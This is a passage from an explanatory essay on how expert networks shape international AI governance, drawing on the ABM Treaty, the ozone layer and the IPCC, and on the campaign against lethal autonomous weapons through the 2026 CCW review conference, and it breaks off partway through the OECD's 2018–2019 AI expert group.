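# Expert networks and shared understandings of risk in international AI governance

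## What epistemic communities are and how their influence can be tested

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Political scientists use the term to explain how governments that disagree on much else come to agree on a technical danger, such as the thinning of the ozone layer or a nuclear arms race. These networks also matter in international AI governance, meaning the treaties, summits, standards and institutions that countries use to try to manage AI together. Most governments cannot judge the technology for themselves, so they rely on scientists, campaigners, company staff and professional testers of AI systems to tell them what could go wrong and what would prevent it.

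A minister in a mid-sized country might have to speak at an international meeting about whether the most capable AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether developers should have to test for that before release. The ministry employs lawyers and economists, but nobody who has trained a large model or run such a test, or who can judge whether an alarming result means much. The national interest depends on how real the danger is. If it is real, the country wants strict rules for everyone, but if it is exaggerated, strict rules mostly protect the foreign companies that can afford to comply. So the minister asks someone outside the ministry, and that person's beliefs may settle the country's position before any bargaining starts.

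### Haas's definition and causal sequence

Most research on that phone call goes back to the American political scientist Peter Haas. Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, starts from the same difficulty: theories of international relations tend to presume that a state knows what it wants, and on technical questions it often does not. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members have four things in common. Specialists who worry about AI and biological weapons can illustrate all of them:

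- Principled beliefs, the values that give members a reason to act. These specialists hold that preventing a mass-casualty attack is worth delaying a useful product.
- Causal beliefs, about what produces the harm and so about which action would prevent it. They think most would-be attackers lack know-how more than materials, and that a chatbot able to coach a beginner would supply it.
- Notions of validity, the group's own standard of evidence. They accept a controlled trial in which beginners with the model get further than beginners with only a search engine. A frightening anecdote does not count.
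- A policy enterprise, the practical project to which members lend their skills. Here it is to make developers run such trials before release and hold back a model that fails.

The advice depends mostly on the causal belief. A biologist who thinks that the hard part is laboratory technique, and that no chatbot can teach it, may share all of these values and still advise the minister to regulate the companies that sell synthetic DNA rather than AI developers.

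Haas's idea of an epistemic community extends beyond natural scientists. Economists or engineers qualify if society values their knowledge enough, and a community can exist within one country. Later writers have used the term even more loosely. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, found 638 works in 54 disciplines that cite Haas's essay, and observed that few of them check whether a group has the four elements. Most use the term for any experts who advise a government, which makes the claim that such groups have influence nearly impossible to refute.

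In Haas's account, epistemic communities gain influence through a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty here means that a government's success depends heavily on what other governments choose, and that it can only partly estimate the consequences of its own actions. To deal with this, officials need to understand how the process they face works, what else it affects and what is likely to follow from each course of action. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions are not enough. Officials do not always notice that they lack this understanding, and often seek it only after a crisis. Sometimes experts cause the shock themselves, when a finding reaches the news.

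Experts then interpret the problem using their own causal beliefs and tests of validity, so two networks can give the same minister different accounts of it. They may tell a government where its interests lie, or point out features of the problem that lead officials to reach that conclusion themselves. An adviser can also eliminate an option by explaining convincingly that it cannot work, although politicians still choose among the options that remain.

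Institutionalisation is the slow stage, in which members of the network take posts in ministries, regulators, advisory committees and international secretariats, and their beliefs become part of reporting duties, budget lines and job descriptions. Governments that were persuaded early press the others. Haas expects that such cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first made it possible. For example, a testing unit that an adviser recommended might continue after the minister loses an election.

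The experts do not have to be right for this sequence to occur, so a network can change policy in several countries on the basis of a mistake. Haas says explicitly that the approach addresses political influence, not whether the advice is correct. He also reports other scholars' complaint that handing decisions to specialists excludes the public.

### Campaigners, lobbyists and people who share a craft

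In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the political scientist Mai'a Cross (2013) sorts groups that bring knowledge to policymakers by what they rely on. Advocacy networks rely on shared ideals and lobbies on a fixed agenda. The policy goals of an epistemic community have to follow from its expert knowledge, and it loses its authority once its audience suspects another motive. Haas illustrates the difference with whaling, where whale biologists, industry managers and environmental campaigners all lobbied the same governments. These groups can be told apart by how each would respond if the evidence changed. If whale counts had been high, the campaigners would still have opposed the hunt and the managers would still have wanted it. The biologists, if they really were an epistemic community, would have changed their advice or withdrawn from the debate.

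A community of practice, unlike an epistemic community, needs only a shared way of doing something. As Cross points out, its members need no policy goal and may not even be aware of the community. Engineers who have all learned to fine-tune models with the same few techniques form one, whether or not any of them has a view on regulation. For a similar reason, a whole profession is not an epistemic community. Economists share methods but disagree about what governments should do. A school of economists with a policy programme, such as the Keynesians of the 1940s, can qualify, however.

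These distinctions are clearer in theory than in practice. Experts may find it hard to withdraw their advice when the data change, because their careers and funding give them reasons not to. Some of the critics Cross reviews suspect that experts follow professional self-interest like everybody else. Others, including the negotiation scholar James Sebenius, argue that experts who want results have to bargain and build coalitions, which makes them behave much like lobbyists. Many of the best-informed people in AI work for the companies under discussion, so it is sensible to check case by case whether a group qualifies as an epistemic community.

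### American arms controllers and the treaty of 1972

Emanuel Adler's study in Haas's special issue, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), has become a standard example. It examines the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. It traces the treaty to ideas that a group of American strategists and scientists had worked out beforehand.

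The central, counterintuitive idea is that a government that wants to avoid nuclear war should limit missile defences, including its own. If one side builds a shield, the other fears that its missiles will no longer get through and builds more, which speeds up the arms race. A shield also makes a crisis more dangerous. Even if it can't stop a full attack, it might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so the side that has it may be tempted to strike first. The other side knows this and therefore has a reason to strike sooner. If both sides remain exposed to retaliation, neither gains by starting a war.

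The economist Thomas Schelling and a circle of physicists, engineers and political scientists, many of them at Harvard and MIT, developed this reasoning around 1960. They could not test it because, as Adler stresses, there had been no nuclear war to learn from. Leaders' expectations of such a war therefore depended on abstract models, which gave the modelers unusual freedom to shape those expectations.

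The group quickly gained access to government. President Kennedy took office in 1961 and made one of its members, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner, White House science adviser. Congress created an arms control agency the same year. Adler credits the community with later helping to put together a coherent agenda for negotiation and thinking through American bargaining positions on missile defence. He also credits its members with drafting norms and rules, researching ways to verify compliance, and proposing reviews after signature and conditions for withdrawal. By the end, many of them were working as partners of politicians, officials and military officers, a much closer relationship than outside advisers usually have.

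The arms control community's ideas had to persuade Moscow as well as Washington. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put the argument against missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected it, replying that defence was moral and attack was not. American and Soviet scientists argued the point throughout the 1960s at the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear weapons. Official talks opened in 1969, and in 1972 the Soviet government signed the treaty limiting missile defences. Adler regards the spread of arms control ideas to the Soviet Union as one of the community's main achievements.

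Historians have since offered a rival account. James Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the search for stability through mutual vulnerability cannot explain the course of the negotiations. If leaders had accepted the theory, they would also have restrained the accuracy and speed of their missiles, which threatened stability at least as much as defences did. Instead the technological race continued through the 1970s and 1980s, and by 1985 Schelling was complaining in print that arms control had gone off the tracks. Cameron argues that both superpowers used treaties to protect their position in the world. They feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons to countries such as India, and they faced restless allies and publics tired of paying for the Cold War. The United States also kept improving its arsenal to reassure allies, regardless of the theory.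 The historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so a senator could vote for it while rejecting Schelling's reasoning.

The two accounts answer at least partly different questions. Cameron explains well why the superpowers wanted an agreement, but his account is less able to explain why they agreed to a ban on defending their own cities. That is a strange concession for two military powers to make unless somebody has given them a reason, and Adler's experts supplied one. The Soviet half of Adler's story is probably weaker, since a government worried about losing a race against American radars and computers could have signed without believing the theory.

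Some researchers, funders and advocates in the AI safety community, which is chiefly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, have read Adler as encouragement. Effective altruism is a movement that has funded much AI safety research. A post on its online forum recommends *The emergence of cooperation*, compares the arms controllers to the movement, and concludes that expert communities can sway powerful institutions by acting strategically. This reading is fair to Adler but leaves out everything Cameron adds.

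### The ozone layer

Unlike Adler's experts, who had models but no data, the scientists in Haas's own case study could measure what they were worried about. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 a British team under Joseph Farman reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut the gases. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that a transnational community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials gathered the evidence, carried it to governments and manufacturers, and so affected the timing and strictness of the rules, which is a narrower and more plausible claim than that scientists saved the ozone layer.

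A chart based on Haas's study, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists as members Rowland, Molina, Farman, scientists from NASA and two US State Department officials. One of those officials was Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, so the network did not have to persuade him. When Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that scientists had played a critical role, he was well placed to know, but he was also describing a network he belonged to.

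As with the missile treaty, another explanation of the ozone treaty gives the experts less credit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, emphasizes the role of chemical companies. The problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave power to the firms that could provide one. On that view, the science mattered, but a treaty this strict also needed manufacturers who saw a way to produce a substitute. An AI minister might similarly ask whether governments would still hear so much about safety testing if the large developers could not do it.

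### How the IPCC works

Climate scientists gained a permanent body to tell all governments what the research shows, which the arms controllers never had. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The IPCC produces scientific assessments, reports in which appointed experts summarise existing research for governments without making policy. It does no research of its own.

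Governments first agree on an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The authors work unpaid. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors must address every comment. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors and received about 78,000 comments.

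In the last and most unusual step, government delegates meet with lead authors, usually for about a week, and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line until nobody objects to any sentence. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without editing.

This procedure gives governments a text that none of them can later disown, since each had the chance to object to every sentence. In Haas's terms, it combines interpretation and institutionalisation in one event. One drawback is that governments can remove material for political reasons. In 2014, delegates cut several charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income from one summary, because some governments feared how negotiators would use them. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. The process is also slow, with a full cycle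 taking six to seven years. The sixth, which the pandemic slowed, ran from 2015 to 2023.

The IPCC's six or seven years between reports is tolerable for the climate because the basic physics does not change in that time. In AI, the leading model of one year is overtaken the next, so an assessment on that schedule would describe systems that nobody uses any more. Designers of AI bodies therefore tend to use the IPCC as a reference point, copying its broad membership or rejecting its pace and line-by-line approval, as the United Nations did with its own scientific panel on AI.

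### Cohesion and power

Much of the research after 1992 treated an epistemic community as something that either exists or does not. Cross proposed in 2013 to treat it as a matter of degree, with more cohesive groups of higher professional standing more likely to change policy. Cross breaks cohesion into features a researcher can look for: competitive selection and thorough, uniform training; frequent meetings, including informal ones in small groups; shared norms about how to argue and reach consensus; and a common culture, or sense of belonging to the same enterprise. A group need not score high on all of these.

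Cross gives the example of a European Union committee of senior military officers from the member states. When a government sends its officer rigid instructions that would break an existing consensus, the officer often skips the meeting and sends a deputy to read out the instructions. The officer thus remains largely loyal to the group despite a direct order.

Cross also doubts that experts need a crisis to influence policy. Uncertainty is normal in international politics, and networks that policymakers already listen to influence policy continually, in small steps. Sometimes the decisive event happens inside the network. Governments agreed on the first international sanitary rules against cholera only after scientists settled their dispute, in the late 1890s, over whether a microbe or foul air caused the disease.

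Cross's hypothesis is plausible but not yet well tested. Testing it risks circularity, because a group that has won tends to look united afterwards. Adler's study also fits poorly with a strong version of the hypothesis. He describes the arms controllers as an aggregation of several factions with common ground against their rivals, yet they got a treaty. Perhaps a modest overlap is enough when the opposition is even more divided. AI is also a difficult case for the hypothesis, because the field has no equivalent of a medical licence, its experts come from computer science, philosophy, law and the military, and how far they agree about risk is disputed.

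Even a cohesive network, though, cannot sway a government strong enough to ignore it. Haas acknowledged from the outset that expert networks influence the form of particular policies, but that the extent to which states follow their preferences depends heavily on the distribution of power between countries. He based this partly on John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who planned the postwar monetary order, whose agreement mattered only in areas removed from day-to-day politics. The arms control case is consistent with this. Adler's group had to convince the two most powerful governments in the world, and from 1961 one of its members advised the president of one of them. A network with equally good arguments but its best contacts in Nairobi or Lisbon could not have produced the ABM Treaty. A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable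 AI systems, so the influence of expert networks on AI governance also depends heavily on whether they can persuade those two governments.

### Knowledge diplomacy

Working with experts can also give governments a reason to meet. Two countries that distrust each other may still fund a joint laboratory, and officials hope the cooperation will spread. In *Knowledge Diplomacy in Action*, a discussion paper for the British Council, Jane Knight calls this knowledge diplomacy, meaning the role of international higher education, research and innovation in building and strengthening relations between countries. Good relations also make joint research easier. Partners have different needs and receive different benefits, and each is supposed to gain. Knight contrasts this with soft power, in which a country uses the appeal of its universities or culture to get its own way. Applied to AI, the term covers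 joint research, exchanges of experts and shared assessments of risk.

The policy scholar Diane Stone (2024), in *Asia-Europe Engagements in Science, Innovation and Education Exchange*, thinks the term does more harm than good. It covers so many activities, from student exchanges to climate science, that speakers can make it mean whatever they need. It makes political relations seem apolitical, including the competition for talented researchers and for places in university rankings. It also implies that the outcome will be good, although states can use even the friendliest exchange to serve their own interests. Stone says the term benefits the British Council, which had to justify its budget; a British government seeking an international role after Brexit; and universities keen to look useful.

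Knight had already conceded some of this, writing that the definition is not neutral, because it implies a positive result, and that strained relations have shut down cooperation between universities. But she has no way to describe an exchange in which one side gains far more than the other, or in which each side hopes to learn the other's secrets. Such exchanges are common in AI. A joint project on making models reliable may reduce the risk of accidents for everyone and also teach a competitor how to build a better model. "Knowledge diplomacy" is a fair name for what the participants say they are attempting, but showing that the benefits were mutual takes separate evidence.

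### Testing for influence

Experts who have met a minister tend to believe they influenced policy, and ministers like to say they listened to the science, so their own accounts are weak evidence of influence. Haas describes the method for testing influence as "straightforward but painstaking". A researcher identifies the members of the network and establishes what they believed, preferably from publications, testimony and speeches that predate the political dispute. The researcher then traces their contacts with decision makers over time, identifies the credible outcomes that their advice ruled out, and tries to explain the same decisions without reference to the network.

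A natural first step is to compare policy before and after the experts gained access. If a government already had the policy, the experts did not cause it. If the policy changed, the researcher checks whether the text reflects the network's beliefs about what causes the harm, since a government may take up a topic the experts raised but act on a different causal theory. Policy after the experts have left shows whether the change lasted. In AI, this comparison is flawed because the technology changes at the same time. If a cabinet begins to worry about chatbots a month after a scientific briefing, its members may have learned more from using a chatbot than from the briefing.

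A second comparison, between countries where the network was active and countries where it was not, helps with that problem because new models reach all countries at about the same time. If governments that never heard from the experts took the same position, something other than the network led them to it. Clean cases are scarce here too, because governments copy each other and the countries with the most AI specialists are also the ones with AI companies to protect.

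Both comparisons can suggest that experts had influence and still mislead, if officials already wanted the result and picked experts who would recommend it. Haas acknowledges that decision makers sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they have chosen for political reasons, and that they can make the experts share the blame if it goes wrong. Dunlop studied this problem in the regulation of growth hormones for cattle and a drug that raises milk yields. Experts in the European Union and the United States read the same evidence differently, and their findings served to justify opposite policies. An observer who studied only one side would have seen officials following scientific advice.

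The best evidence of whether experts influenced a policy comes from dates and appointments. It matters whether officials had committed themselves before the advice arrived, who chose the experts, and which equally qualified people were passed over. It also matters whether following the advice ever meant giving up something the officials wanted. Experts can have influence even when a government picks them to justify its policy, because they sometimes take the policy further than it intended. The American government selected the arms controllers, as Cross notes, which counts against their independence. But American politicians, left to themselves, wanted a missile defence. In September 1967, three months after McNamara had lectured Kosygin on its dangers, the Johnson administration announced that it would build a limited system anyway. Five years later, the United States signed a treaty giving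 up most of what those politicians had wanted.

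## Scientists and campaigners against autonomous weapons

The people who want to ban autonomous weapons have mostly worked outside government, in universities and non-governmental organisations, whereas the arms controllers behind the ABM Treaty advised one of the two governments whose signatures they needed. Several of the states that the campaigners need to persuade are building the weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further intervention by a person. An example is a drone that searches an area by itself and dives on whatever its software recognises as a tank. A drone that a pilot steers by video link is not autonomous, however sophisticated it is.

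### Getting onto the agenda

The network began in 2009, when the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They had credentials and arguments but little access to diplomats. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who followed their efforts in *Lost Causes* (2014), argues that a new cause gets little hearing until one of a few large gatekeeper organisations adopts it. Human Rights Watch did so in November 2012, when it published a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic calling for autonomous weapons to be banned before they existed. The following April it launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other organisations. ICRAC joined the steering committee, and so did Pugwash, whose conferences had once brought American and Soviet scientists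 together to argue about missile defence. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked governments to suspend work on the weapons.

In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to take up autonomous weapons, which had not been a topic under the convention before. This was quick for disarmament. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations, and many of the delegates are career diplomats. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield credits AI specialists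 with key roles in winning over the disarmament organisations and establishing the UN process.

AI researchers joined the campaign in large numbers in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by the time Belfield wrote. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and warned of an arms race. Because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need rare materials, the signatories expected them to become cheap and spread to black markets, and from there to terrorists and warlords. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

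### What members believed about the harm

The signatories' fear of cheap weapons in the wrong hands was only one of the network's causal beliefs. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and Sharkey's main argument was that machines cannot do this reliably. A rifle is weak evidence that someone is a combatant, because farmers carry rifles too, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. To judge such cases, a machine would have to understand what people intend. Sharkey's argument is an empirical claim about technology, and he made it when computers were still poor at recognising objects in photographs. They have since become very good at that, but recognising a surrender is harder than recognising an object.

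Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills a civilian. A court can try a soldier for murder, but the weapon's programmer may not have foreseen the killing, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Events in Ukraine have made this less hypothetical. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that used AI to identify targets and killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier, probably the first such deaths. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." In July 2026, a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

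Altmann in particular has argued that autonomy speeds up escalation when two armies' weapons interact. If each side's machines react to the other's within seconds, a false alarm could become a battle before any commander has understood it. Stock markets offer a partial analogy, since trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices plunging within minutes in May 2010. *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, a 2026 opinion piece from Common Dreams, still makes the argument. There has never been much evidence for or against it, and its supporters, like the nuclear strategists of 1960, reason from models about a kind of war that has not happened.

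Some specialists close to the military concluded instead that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose research the US Army had funded, argued that a machine could eventually behave better than a soldier. It would not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until a target was identified, and it would not act out of revenge. The American delegation argued in Geneva in 2018 that autonomous guidance could make attacks more precise, so that an army would need fewer or smaller munitions to destroy the same target.

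Arkin and Sharkey disagreed less than their public debates suggested. Arkin compared future machines with real soldiers, while Sharkey compared existing machines with legal requirements, so both could be right. Arkin also supported a moratorium until the machines had been shown to perform well enough.

Haas's whaling example suggests a way to classify the network. If careful trials showed an autonomous weapon making fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, a roboticist who opposed it only because it confuses civilians with combatants ought to change position. Many campaigners would not, because they also believe that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity however accurate the machine is, and no trial can refute that. The signatories of 2015 would have more reason to worry, since a weapon that works well spreads faster. Most of the campaign therefore looks like an advocacy network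 with an epistemic community inside it. The campaign's members could agree on a ban without agreeing about why the weapons were dangerous.

### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" held the scientists and campaigners together. Article 36, a small British organisation named after the legal provision that requires states to review new weapons, introduced it in a paper in April 2013. The phrase shifted the argument from which machines to forbid to what a person must do. On most accounts, an operator has to know what the weapon will attack, where and for how long, and must have time to stop it. Lawyers could see it as a way to assign responsibility, and roboticists could see it as a safeguard against bad recognition software. Diplomats could easily endorse it, because no government wants to argue that human control need not be meaningful.

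The phrase spread quickly. Several delegations were using it at the first Geneva meeting in 2014, and a year later the AI researchers used it in their letter to define the weapons they wanted banned. People who do not want a ban have since adopted it too. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026), published in a defence journal, lists it among the measures armed forces should adopt as they bring AI into their operations. The influence of experts is unusually easy to trace here, because a known group coined the phrase at a known date and governments repeated it afterwards.

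The campaigners' influence is much less visible in American policy. The Pentagon issued its own directive in November 2012, two days after the Human Rights Watch report and before the campaign existed. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise judgment when they approve a design or order an attack, whereas "control" suggests someone supervising the weapon as it strikes. The United States has kept this wording. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles that preserve human responsibility for the use of weapons but leave out "meaningful human control". Later drafts in Geneva combined the two terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

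Critics also doubt that human oversight works. Its supporters tend to picture someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls Petrov but argues that the dangers of AI-enabled weapons remain even when a person makes the final decision. An operator who has twenty seconds to decide, and who has seen the software be right all week, may approve whatever it proposes. In an op-ed summarised by the Asser Institute, the legal researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that governments have debated how to preserve human control but neglected the question of who is accountable for a killing when no human was in control.

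### Researchers as experts and as employees

Belfield looked at the AI researchers in two ways, as an epistemic community and as a workforce that can bargain with its employers. For the first, Belfield took from Cross five conditions under which expert communities tend to persuade:

- The issue is uncertain and decision-makers care about it.
- The experts have access to the people who decide, and understand what the other participants want.
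- The problem involves technical systems and respected numbers, and the experts' goals fit the norms of the institutions they address.
- The experts arrive early, or while the decision is still in the hands of technical officials.
- The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.

Belfield judged that AI researchers broadly met all five. On access, for example, they had correctly anticipated the positions of national delegations in Geneva. But Belfield also named several weaknesses. There were no figures for the humanitarian harm of weapons not yet deployed. The terms of the debate would harden with time, and a rival network of people who favoured working with armed forces might become more cohesive. Other scholars already doubted that experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what the arms controllers had done. Belfield, who drew on anonymous interviews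 with activists and diplomats and belonged to the research community under study, was more hopeful overall.

The workforce analysis explains successes that had little to do with persuasion. In April 2018 fifty researchers pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected that its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not. In the same month about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The researchers and employees had leverage because they were hard to replace. Specialists with little or no experience in industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and in a small British survey 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought harmful, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield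 also describes employees as holding a veto. The American government and the companies' managers both wanted more military work, but it could not go ahead widely while staff refused to do it.

A staff veto is useful, but it lasts only while staff are scarce and willing to refuse. Managers can give in to a boycott without changing their views about the weapons. Belfield expected the supply of trained people to grow, and noted that few of them belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. He claimed only that the protests had paused the relationship between the Pentagon and technology companies, and perhaps complicated it for good. The effect proved closer to a pause. In February 2025, Google withdrew its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

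### Majorities in New York, consensus in Geneva

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Austria and other treaty supporters therefore also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In November 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee, on which every UN member sits, approved a first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Later resolutions passed by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025. Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

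The resolutions are not binding, and they asked for reports and further talks, so voting for them committed states to little. Fewer states supported actual negotiations, but the number was growing. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own monitoring project, records that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft, and that more than 70 accepted it as a basis a year later.

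The expert group's Dutch chair had been revising that draft since 2024, under instructions to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that delegates from 128 countries agreed on a final version in early September 2026. It included an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the talks had lacked for a decade. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but doubts that the description settles much. Earlier drafts covered only components functionally integrated with a weapon, while the final one covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find and attack a target. Under this looser wording, a weapon might include sensors and computers that merely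 could supply data for an attack, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. States might then have to review the legality of such equipment as if it were arms. The chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

After three years of talks, negotiators had dropped the campaigners' language on human control and on protection from this version, the South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21) reported in *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The core of the new description, a system that selects and engages targets without intervention by a human operator, is close to the definition in the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

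The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In a video message to the conference, he asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and a clear majority backed the idea early in the week.

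According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the proposal's main provisions were all in square brackets by Thursday evening, meaning that somebody disputed them. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen in the closed meeting, and hardly anyone knew what that was. The supporters then gave up one point after another through the night. Around two in the morning, under the text, states would still negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, though no longer necessarily a treaty. The Russian delegation, which had said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, reportedly objected to that wording too. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but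 ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and again asked for binding rules to preserve meaningful human control.

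### Why there is still no ban

Belfield wrote in 2020 that the network had put autonomous weapons firmly on the international agenda without winning a ban, and that its prospects resembled those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. The first statement is still true, but the comparison no longer fits well. Both earlier campaigns had a treaty within about five years of their launch, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is now thirteen years old and still has none.

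The consensus rule explains the wording of November's decision but not the absence of a treaty. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns faced the same rule in the same forum, and sympathetic governments wrote their treaties elsewhere. The campaign against autonomous weapons counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument during the review conference, according to JURIST, and those states could do the same. They have held back at least in part because a treaty without the main producers would restrain few of these weapons.

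Disagreement among experts has probably mattered least. It gave the American delegation a respectable humanitarian argument in 2018, but by 2026 the dispute in Geneva was about whether existing law was enough, and Russia did not need support from technical experts to reject a verb in the negotiating text.

The interests of the military powers are the main obstacle, and the war in Ukraine has strengthened them. Belfield had pointed to the lack of figures on harm, which earlier campaigns could draw from hospital records and minefields. Such evidence has started to appear, but only because armies have started to use the weapons, and an army that relies on a weapon is harder to persuade to give it up. The strategists Adler studied faced governments that wanted missile defences just as much. They argued that restraint would make the United States and the Soviet Union themselves safer, whereas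 the campaigners against autonomous weapons have argued mainly on behalf of civilians. The campaigners have done the least to substantiate their claim about escalation, although it is the one most likely to appeal to generals in Washington or Moscow.

Løvold argues that states serious about rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The 1997 landmine treaty indicates what that could achieve and how far it might reach. More than 160 countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have withdrawn.

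## Expert drafting groups at the OECD and in Europe

In 2018 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies that issues non-binding standards, asked an expert group to outline principles for AI. The European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, appointed its own expert group the same year. These specialists drafted text from the start, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons spent a decade trying to get their words into texts that governments controlled. Legislators have since adopted some of what the two groups wrote and ignored much of the rest.

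### The OECD's fifty-five experts

In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee, which consists of national delegates, agreed to form the expert group. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019.

The OECD listed 55 participants, 31 of whom came through country delegations. Most of these delegates were civil servants, from offices such as the US State Department and the Danish Business Authority, though a few countries sent academics. Business had four seats, the European Commission, trade unions and civil society had two each, and the technical community had one. The other 13 participants were invited individually. They included policy staff from the AI developers OpenAI and DeepMind, researchers from Harvard and MIT, and an official from UNESCO, the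 UN's agency for education, science and culture. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, took part, but nobody represented China. The chair, the South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min, also chaired the committee that had commissioned the work and would receive the result.

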